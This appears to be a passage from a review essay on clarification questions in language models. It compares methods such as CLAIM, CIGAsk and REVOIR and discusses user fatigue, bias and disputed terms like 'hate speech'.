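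Choosing the objects with the highest entropy did much worse than the other methods, so Pillai and colleagues dropped it early. An odd object can leave a system very uncertain and still teach it little about ordinary ones. (The entropy in that test concerned which visual group an object belonged to, not what a word meant, so the result doesn't count against expected information gain in general.)

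### Language models that ask before they answer

Language models often answer an unclear request instead of asking about it, and just giving them the choice doesn't solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) prompted a small open model to either ask or answer. It asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Four methods from 2026 estimate uncertainty more carefully. Researchers mostly trained or tested them with simulated users, which are language models that receive the user's true intention and answer questions about it.

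*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures disagreement among five language models that answer the same request. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy from the group sizes. An entropy of .45 or more counts in favour of asking a clarification question. This is a low threshold, because the entropy is already .72 bits (or .50 with natural logarithms) when only one of the five answers differs. Another model judges whether the request lacks something important. If the two signals conflict, a further model decides whether to ask.

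To choose what to ask, the system writes three questions and simulates an answer to each. The five models then respond to the request again with each simulated answer included, and the system keeps the question that reduced the entropy most. Doing this for every user would be slow, so the researchers used it only to produce about 10,000 examples, then trained a single model on them to decide in one step.

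The trained model beat an earlier method, ClariLM, on seven of 12 measures, although ClariLM had learned from about 120,000 examples. In a comparison without the final stage of training, selecting questions by information gain raised the share that were about the right missing detail from 43% to 55% on one test. Experts and ordinary users mostly preferred the model's output to that of other models or saw no difference, but they were judging questions about other people's requests, not getting help with their own.

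Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to assist customer-service agents. (An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a shop's order system.) The small model watches what the agent does and can interrupt with a question for the customer. During training, each question earned the reward

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

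G is the customer's true goal, written out in L tokens, and x is the conversation so far. Q is the question and A is the answer. The reward is positive if the question and answer raise the probability the model assigns to the true goal, and asking no question earns zero. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model rated as good, one agent succeeded less often than it did without asking questions.

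Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 0.3 extra steps per task. This 3.7-point gain may be slightly overstated, since the results for the separate agents average 27.0% rather than 27.3%. Most of the gain came from airline tasks, where success rose 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 for retail. Because there were only 50 airline tasks and 115 retail ones, counting every task equally lowers the gain to about 2.6 points.

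Unclear requests explain only a small part of the failures. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague requests, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18% when it received the customer's full intention at the start. The questions therefore gave nearly all the benefit of a complete request, but the agent still failed on more than 80% of tasks.

CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a similar reward. It compares the probability of the correct answer when the user's reply is included with the probability when the reply is removed. A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, because results were much worse when the model in training scored its own questions. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains .3 for asking about an ambiguous question, loses .3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one, and gets nothing for answering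 a clear question directly.

In a test on questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. That is a big improvement on prompting, but most of its requests would be unnecessary because only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. Out of every 1,000 questions, the model would query roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 220 clear ones.

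*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the value-of-information rule directly. The method, REVOIR, keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user wants. It writes several possible questions, simulates how the user would answer each one under different guesses, and estimates how much asking it would improve the final action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that used information gain instead gave answers of similar quality but asked more questions.

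In simulated household tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a system that always asked.

Users can often correct a wrong answer, so a system's first attempt works partly as a question, but most methods assume that the conversation ends when the system acts. When the researchers allowed corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions and also needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods they compared needed more. They found no such judgement about when to ask in ordinary reasoning models, which mostly asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort.

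| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | Main result | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Disagreement among five models' answers | Better than an earlier method on 7 of 12 measures | Simulated in training; people compared the results |
| Deng and colleagues | Change in the probability of the true goal | 3.7 points more success, 0.3 extra steps | Simulated |
| CIGAsk | Change in the probability of the correct answer, plus labels for ambiguity | Asked about 87% of ambiguous and 26% of clear questions | Simulated |
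| REVOIR | Weighted guesses about the user's intention | 13–15 points above a fine-tuned model, with a fifth of the questions | Simulated; people checked a sample |

The tasks differ too much for these results to show which method is best. A more important limit is that all four methods clarify what a person wants from a request, not which learned concept a word names. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user has left out the year, but the term itself isn't ambiguous. Supplying the year doesn't change the model's internal link between the term and a concept.

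The robot's questions differed because each answer changed which objects a word referred to. A comparable test for an image model would show the user photographs from two clusters, ask which ones the word refers to, and check the new link between word and cluster on photographs that neither the user nor the model had seen.

### Users who tire, don't know or bring their own bias

Real users, unlike simulated ones, get tired of questions. In the robot trial, successful conversations about moving an object took about 20 questions, and few workers completed one. Fatigue may be one reason, but this was also the most complicated task, and Thomason and colleagues suggest that an easier interface and better pay would help.

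The usual reply is that the cost of asking should include the user's patience. That works only if the cost is realistic, and so far researchers have chosen it instead of measuring it. In the household tasks, REVOIR treated each question as costing .0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. At that price, a question is worth asking if it raises the share of satisfied preferences by more than a twentieth of a percentage point, and few people would be that patient. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the price very low because the methods they compared it with ignored cost.)

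Too many questions can also lower performance even when there is no person to get tired of answering them. Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, which made their system ask more often. Average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell as they raised the limit further. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

Another objection is that the person may not know the answer. If people say "I don't know" half the time, whatever they mean, the question about machines gains half a bit instead of one. Wrong answers do more damage. If 10% of the answers are wrong at random, the gain falls to .53 bits, so a 10% error rate reduces it about as much as getting no answer half the time. That assumes the system allows for mistakes. If it treats every answer as correct, it will be confidently wrong one time in ten. Simulated users mostly have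 the correct answer in their instructions, which Deng and colleagues and Li and colleagues list as a limitation. REVOIR still performed reasonably well with a simulated user that paid little attention, but no real users have tested it.

One way round this is to ask people to do something rather than define a word. Someone who couldn't define "rattling" could still pick up an object that rattles. This matters most for unnamed concepts, because people can often recognise a group from examples when they can't describe it. Corrections help for the same reason, since a user who couldn't have said beforehand which wedding photographs they wanted may see at once that the results are wrong.

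People's answers also reflect their own biases. This does little harm when the answer serves only the person who gave it. If someone wants wedding pictures for their own album, their idea of a wedding is the right one. The bias becomes a problem when a system applies one person's answer to everyone. The robot system pooled its workers' labels, which avoids relying on one person but hides differences between speakers. Keeping separate records for each person or group would preserve those differences.

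A system's own bias can affect whether it asks a clarification question. If all five of CLAIM's models associate weddings with a white dress and a dark suit, their answers will agree and the entropy will be zero, which gives the system no reason to ask. A bias that all the models share is therefore the hardest to detect through disagreement, though the extra model that looks for missing information might still detect it. CIGAsk has a similar weakness because it learned what counts as ambiguous from annotators' labels. Li and colleagues warn that it may work unevenly across people who phrase their questions differently.

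### Words that nobody can settle alone

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) is about terms like "hate speech", whose meaning nobody has the authority to decide. Ambiguity collapse happens when a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out or dispute its meaning. The paper excludes words like "crane", which have one correct meaning in context, known to the person who typed them.

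In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to check its library for books that depict "sex acts", which state law had prohibited. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the Bible is a borderline case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite research showing that different models use different implicit definitions of "hate speech". A platform that chooses a model to moderate its posts therefore also chooses a definition, perhaps without noticing.

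People and institutions also regularly decide what unclear words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because they apply the same tendencies to a huge number of cases, users often treat their output as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. A judge who decides whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" has to give reasons, and others can criticise the decision or appeal against it.

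Clarification questions are one of the proposed remedies. They should work for a parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate" for their child, because the parent is entitled to decide. They work less well for a moderator whose decision applies to everyone on a platform. Suppose half the public would call a certain post hate speech and half wouldn't. The entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a word with two equally likely meanings. If the system asks one moderator, its uncertainty drops to zero, but the public is as divided as before. Expected information gain assumes that there is a correct meaning and that the person answering knows it, but for a disputed term the entropy measures disagreement among people.

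Another of their suggestions suits disputed terms better. It is a moderation system that judges each post against several rewordings of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. Like CLAIM, it treats disagreement as a warning, but it refers the question to people who can change the rule and are accountable for it. Agreement among models wouldn't settle the dispute, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it could be worse than disagreement because it would make a disputed interpretation look like the only one.

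Their paper is a conceptual argument whose examples make the risks plausible but don't show how often the harm occurs. A platform also has to keep or remove each post, so it must act on one interpretation, and the paper accepts that models often need to choose one. Its strongest point is about who makes that choice and whether the people affected can challenge it.

### Repairing a concept during joint work

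Agreeing on what words mean is easier when only two collaborators need to agree. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. Both interpretations fit the words. A multiple-choice question might not help here, because the system's options may not include what the person has in mind.

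The framework describes each side's interpretation as a frame, which contains the attributes that matter (such as colour or the amount of text), their values, how they depend on one another, any fixed requirements, and what takes priority. Comparing frames can show where the two sides differ. They may disagree about whether the amount of text matters, or agree that it matters but want different amounts.

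People can then repair the mismatch in three ways. They can add facts about the situation, such as that children will see the poster from across a school hallway. They can change how the system approaches the task by telling it to imagine a children's museum instead of a birthday party. Or they can edit the frame directly, for example by putting readability ahead of novelty. Either side may revise its idea, and both may end up with one that neither had at the start. The exchange ends when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task. This resembles the value-of-information rule, since a difference that wouldn't change the poster isn't worth discussing.

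Subramonyam and colleagues apply the framework to problems that users had reported with existing tools. One tool wrote quiz questions from textbook passages but sometimes missed what was important. In their reworked version, it would list what it counts as important, such as how often a name appears. The teacher could delete that item, ask what a student should be able to apply to a new problem, and give more weight to causes. These are worked examples, not trials, so they don't show that editing a frame gets better results than rewriting the prompt.

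Subramonyam and colleagues also acknowledge that the frame on the screen may not match what happens inside the model. A teacher could delete "how often a name appears" from it and get better questions while the model still relied on that concept elsewhere. To check whether the edit changed the model's use of the concept, researchers would have to identify features that track how often names appear and test whether switching them off still changed the quiz.
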